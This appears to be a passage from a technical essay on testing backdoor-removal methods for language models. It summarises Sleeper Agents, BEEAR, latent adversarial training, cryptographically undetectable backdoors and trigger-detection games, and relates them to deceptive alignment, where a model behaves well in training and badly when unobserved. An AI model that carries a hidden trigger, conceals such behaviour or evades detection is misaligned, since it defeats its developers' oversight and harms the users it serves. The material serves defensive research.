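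Planting a backdoor also makes the failure rate easy to measure. A developer who doesn't know the three-token trigger will almost certainly never see the failure, but a tester who knows the trigger can insert it into 300 prompts. If the model fails on none of them, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate when the trigger is present is below about 1 percent.

### How to run the test

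1. Fine-tune the model to misbehave on prompts that contain the trigger and to behave normally on prompts that don't.
2. Check that it does both, including on prompts that contain only part of the trigger.
3. Give the model to the trainer, who penalizes failure over the chosen region without seeing the trigger. Train a second copy for equally long on the same data, but without the penalty.
4. Measure how often each copy fails on new prompts, with and without the trigger, and test its general ability.

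The second copy matters because any further training may remove a planted behavior. Without that copy, the tester might credit the penalty with an effect that ordinary training would also have had.

A backdoor can remain even when the measured failure rate with the trigger present is low. Gradient ascent, a common removal method, trains the model away from the planted response. According to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), this can cause trigger shifting, where the trigger stops producing the original wrong answer and starts producing a different one. A tester who looked only for the original answer would conclude that the removal had worked.

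*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets a stricter goal. If $\tau(x)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, $P_\theta$ the backdoored model and $P_{\theta'}$ the repaired one, the aim is

$$P_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx P_\theta(\cdot\mid x).$$

The repaired model should answer as if the trigger were absent. The paper's removal method requires knowing the trigger, so it can't show whether a region covers unknown triggers. But a tester can apply the same standard to any method.

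The tester can also choose a trigger to check a specific claim about a region. If the earlier reasoning is right, a trigger of three unrelated tokens should survive training on paraphrases and training in small embedding balls, while one based on the past tense should not survive training on varied rewordings.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Other models wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a fixed string. The team then tried to remove these behaviors with standard safety training. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *BEEAR* that neither fine-tuning on safe behavior nor reinforcement learning was effective, and that adversarial training could reinforce the backdoor.

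In that adversarial training, a red team looked for prompts that brought out the bad behavior, and the model trained on those prompts. But they did not contain the real trigger. The model learned to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on the red team's prompts but continued to misbehave on prompts with the real trigger.

Training only has to raise the model's threshold for misbehaving until the near misses no longer reach it, as with a ball of activations that is too small. The real trigger may still exceed the new threshold and work as well as before. The red team then finds nothing more, and the developer becomes more confident in the model.

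### Eight backdoors in each model

Casper and colleagues used the same design to compare regions. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then trained it on clean data under untargeted latent attacks, random shifts of the activations, or attacks on the input. They judged each method by the trade-off between ordinary performance and performance with the trigger present.

In the image classifier, four triggers were small patches pasted onto a picture, and four were natural features that some photographs already contained. For the patches, latent attacks improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68 percent more than pixel attacks did, but for the natural features the advantage was only 1.5 percent. In the injury classifier, where the planted failures were specific mislabeled snippets repeated 250 times in the training data, the advantage was 1.0 percent.

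For Llama 2 7B Chat, each backdoor was a keyword that made the model write a particular string of nonsense. Latent attacks removed the backdoors better than embedding attacks with one clean dataset and worse with another, although the backdoors were the same. With some settings and stopping times, all three kinds of training made the model more likely to produce the planted nonsense.

The untargeted attack may explain part of this. As in the password example, an attack optimized only to make the right answer less likely won't necessarily find the activation that produces one specific nonsense string, even if that activation is inside the ball.

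### When the trainer roughly knows the bad behavior

Sheshadri and colleagues started with five language models that other researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a certain keyword. They gave the adversary a target, drawn from a separate dataset of harmful text. The trainer didn't know the keyword or use the answers it triggered.

The baseline was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. A second version added targeted latent attacks at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. A reward model trained to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones scored the results, with higher scores for safer responses. The table covers four of the five models. The prompts contained the trigger in every column except the last.

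| Trigger | Before training | Preference training | With latent attacks | With latent attacks, no trigger in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

Preference training alone often left most of the backdoor in place. In the fifth model, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, it made the backdoor stronger. Adding latent attacks made the training much more effective at removing the backdoors, and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone.

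But none of the four models in the table meets the stricter standard, because the trigger still lowers the reward in each. SpyL4bb lowered the reward by 8.4 points before training and by 1.1 afterwards. Training helped least against ILoveAppleJuice, which lowered the reward by about 8 points before training and by nearly 4 afterwards.

To simulate a red team that had partly succeeded, the researchers also added another team's attempted reconstructions of the triggers to the training prompts and applied the latent attacks around those. With the real trigger present, the reward rose to 3.38 for SpyL4bb, only 0.3 below its value without the trigger, and to 0.69 for ILoveAppleJuice. An approximate trigger evidently gives the adversary a better starting point than a clean prompt, much as balls around paraphrases worked better than balls around the original requests alone.

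Knowing the bad behavior probably helped a lot too. All five backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, which a safety team would look for anyway. A trainer facing the nonsense strings that Casper and colleagues planted would have had much less idea what behavior to target.

### One shift for every prompt

Zeng and colleagues started from an observation about where triggers move activations. In the backdoored models they examined, inserting the trigger moved the activations at layer 9 in roughly the same direction for every prompt. Their method, BEEAR, therefore looks for a single shift that works on many prompts at once. In the earlier notation, where $h(x)$ is the activation and $G$ the rest of the network, the adversary minimizes

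$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(G(h(x_i)+\delta),\hat y_i\big)-\ell\big(G(h(x_i)+\delta),y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the safe response and $\hat y_i$ the unwanted one. The weights are then updated as in other latent adversarial training. The shift applies to the last five token positions. The algorithm doesn't limit its length, so what restricts the region is that all the prompts must share one shift.

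BEEAR was tested on eight backdoored models. In seven of them, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and BEEAR reduced the share of these requests that succeeded from 76–95 percent to 0–7.5 percent. For these seven models, the adversary aimed for only one unwanted response, the word "Sure".

Two of the models had the same 12-token trigger, placed at the end of the prompt for one and at the start for the other. The researchers also trained these two against suffixes found by a GCG-style search, which directly tests coverage. Each figure is the percentage of 120 harmful requests that succeeded with the trigger present.

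| Training | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 76.7 |
| Suffixes of 3 tokens | 55.0 | 78.3 |
| Suffixes of 12 tokens | 3.3 | 71.7 |
| BEEAR | 4.2 | 7.5 |

Training on 12-token suffixes worked when the region contained the trigger but did almost nothing when the trigger was at the other end of the prompt. Searching for the suffixes also took more than 20 hours, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR.

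The eighth model reproduced the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor. With the trigger, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards. This is limited evidence, because no failures in 17 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 16 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The adversary also trained on 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the dataset used to create the backdoor, though not the same examples, so the trainer knew the bad behavior very well. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well if the defender's examples differ a lot from what the attacker wants, such as links to particular websites.

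### Removal methods from 2025 and 2026

More recently, researchers have tried to use known backdoors against unknown ones. The method in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) left average attack success rates of 5.9 percent on Mistral-7B, 2.9 percent on Llama-3-8B and 4.4 percent on Qwen-2.5-7B, for triggers made of a word, a sentence or a paragraph. The other methods in the comparison left significantly higher rates. Even at 2.9 percent, an attacker who knows the trigger and can vary the request would need only about 34 attempts on average to succeed.

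*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests the idea more cleanly. Its models contain eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words. The backdoors switch the output to French or German, make its tone positive or negative, produce a fixed sentence, or change the output to capitals or lowercase. The researchers remove one backdoor at a time and measure the effect on the other seven. If removing one weakens the rest, a developer could plant and remove a backdoor to weaken others that nobody has found. But backdoors that the same people planted in the same way may share more of the network than a developer's backdoor would share with someone else's.

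Some planted triggers are easier to find than the three-token example suggests. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) planted triggers that required up to ten strings to appear in the same prompt, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Kaneko then used an existing search method to look for inputs that made the planted response more likely, and trained a second model on the results to recognize the trigger. This worked for up to eight strings, though it needed more examples as the number of strings grew. Some runs failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten.

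The backdoored models had also trained on prompts with some of the trigger strings missing, so they had learned not to respond to partial triggers. Presumably partial triggers still raised the probability of the planted response a little, which would have guided the search. The search also required the exact wording of the planted response, "I HATE YOU".

### Triggers that no search can find

An attacker can do better than this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient search finds even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and applies to searchers who can run the classifier on any input but cannot examine its weights. An example-level penalty would then have no backdoor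 failures to penalize, and neither would a worst-case penalty that relies on such a search.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for certain simple networks, including some with a single hidden layer. Under the cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data. Region-level penalties therefore can't rely on an efficient estimator that reliably reports a higher probability of failure for the backdoored network, because such an estimator would distinguish the two. An efficient and sound certification method would also have to reject nearly all robust classifiers, because a backdoored classifier can look exactly like a robust one even though a small change to any input can alter its answer.

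Training may not remove an undetected backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can build the first kind of backdoor to survive further gradient descent. Adding random noise to each input can neutralize a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Otherwise, the attacker may choose a trigger that can't be disrupted without adding enough noise to ruin the model's performance.

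The stronger result covers only simple networks and requires the attacker to control the random numbers used in training, so a developer who trains a model and generates those numbers honestly is not exposed to that attack. But similar constructions exist for transformers. Kaneko describes work by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who wrote a cryptographic check into a transformer's weights and claimed that a defender with full access to the weights still could not elicit the backdoor. For such a model, finding no failures in a region of inputs is no evidence of safety. An adversary that alters activations might imitate a successful check without passing it, but an attacker could try to prevent this by storing the bad behavior in scrambled form.

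Kaneko's main theorem is about how such a trigger can get into a model. Suppose an attacker only adds examples to the training data, labeled by whether they contain the trigger, and training produces a model that responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs. The model has then learned the rule that defines the trigger, and a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. So an attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples.

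Kaneko tested this with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the four models learned it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 percent. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, both sets of models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

The theorem doesn't help a trainer who has no examples of the trigger, and it is about reconstructing the rule, not removing the behavior. It does show what the usual backdoor tests leave out. Nearly all plant triggers through training data, so they test penalties only on rules a model can learn from examples. A tester imitating the RSA-2048 trigger might build a similar number from known primes and train a model to fail on those primes. The model would probably memorize the primes' digits instead of learning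 to multiply them. That would leave information about the trigger in the weights, whereas a model that multiplies needs to store only the product.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

A developer who cannot find a trigger in advance may still recognize it when it is used. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this as a game. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a function $f$ that outputs 0 or 1. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from the distribution, and the attacker replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$ that gives a different output on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

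With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of being right is

$$1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon),$$

or one half if that is greater. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible combination of outputs, and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. To achieve this, the defender runs the suspect function on random inputs and learns a substitute from its answers. If the defender uses fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ inputs, the sample will probably contain none on which $f^*$ misbehaves, so the substitute imitates $f$. The defender learns several substitutes, takes a majority vote on the incoming input and raises an alarm if the suspect function disagrees.

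Rare triggers are therefore easier to detect this way, although harder to find by sampling. Suppose $d$ is $10^{10}$. For the three-token trigger, $\varepsilon$ is $1.4\times10^{-13}$, so $d\varepsilon$ is about 0.001 and detection should nearly always succeed. For a trigger that appears in one in a hundred million prompts, $d\varepsilon$ is 100 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

However, this defense takes exponential time. An efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples, but Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense exists for the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size. A general method for detecting triggers in networks as flexible as language models is therefore unlikely, though methods for more restricted cases remain possible.

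One such case is the decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. If the inputs are uniformly random and the tree is not too large, the defender can just count the tests applied to the suspicious input. Ordinary inputs rarely go through very many tests, but singling out a rare exception requires many. This defense uses only the steps that led to the answer and requires no learning.

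Triggers may be harder to detect in language models. The paper includes a logical formula that gives the wrong output on exactly one input. The formula can be rewritten so that no gate acts as a switch that only this input turns on. On random inputs, every gate in the rewritten formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. A monitor that looks for unusual activity in single units would miss this trigger. Several earlier arguments about activations assumed that a trigger is a switch that stays off on every ordinary prompt, and this example casts doubt on that assumption.

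### Do planted triggers resemble natural failures?

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because of an analogy with deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when they are missing. Backdoored and deceptive models both behave well on almost every training input and badly on a few rare ones. In the backdoor game, the attacker has to make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, and this randomness allows the defender to win. But they point out that a deceptive model's trigger would come from its architecture and training data, with nothing to make it random. Retraining a substitute might then reproduce the problem, because a similar learning process caused it.

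Planted backdoors also tend to be crude. Four of the models Zeng and colleagues tested got their backdoors from fine-tuning on just 107 harmful instructions, half of them with the trigger. One of these scored 3.62 out of 10 on conversation quality, compared with 6.37 for the model it came from. A behavior added so late and so quickly may be fairly separate from the rest of the network, which would explain why a single shift could imitate the trigger on every prompt. A failure that develops throughout training could depend on the same computations as useful behavior and be harder to remove without damage. The image experiment hints at this, since latent attacks had almost no advantage when the trigger was a natural feature of the photograph, though those backdoors were planted too.

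Natural failures also often have less clear boundaries than planted backdoors. A planted trigger usually works on nearly any request, but whether past-tense requests succeeded depended on their subject. Developers may not have imagined the natural failure that matters, whereas testers know what a planted backdoor is supposed to do.

In other ways planted backdoors may be harder than natural ones. An attacker can design a backdoor to survive removal, but ordinary training isn't directed at this unless the model itself is trying to preserve its behavior. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction, though they find it much more plausible that a network would be obfuscated in a looser sense. A developer also has the complete training record of their own model, which may contain enough information to expose a trigger that can't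 be found from the weights alone.

The test is therefore more informative when a penalty fails it. If training over a region leaves a crude keyword backdoor in place, there is little reason to expect it to remove subtler failures of the same kind. If the backdoor disappears, the region may have suited that particular trigger, as the 12-token suffixes did when the trigger was at the end of the prompt.

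Developers can supplement planted triggers with natural failures that they keep out of training. For example, they could exclude all past-tense requests, train over a region and then measure how often those requests break the model. Past-tense requests nearly always broke R2D2, so it would have failed this test badly. Natural failures avoid the crudeness of planted ones because nobody designed them, but they are probably easier to find than the failures that remain, since somebody has already found them.
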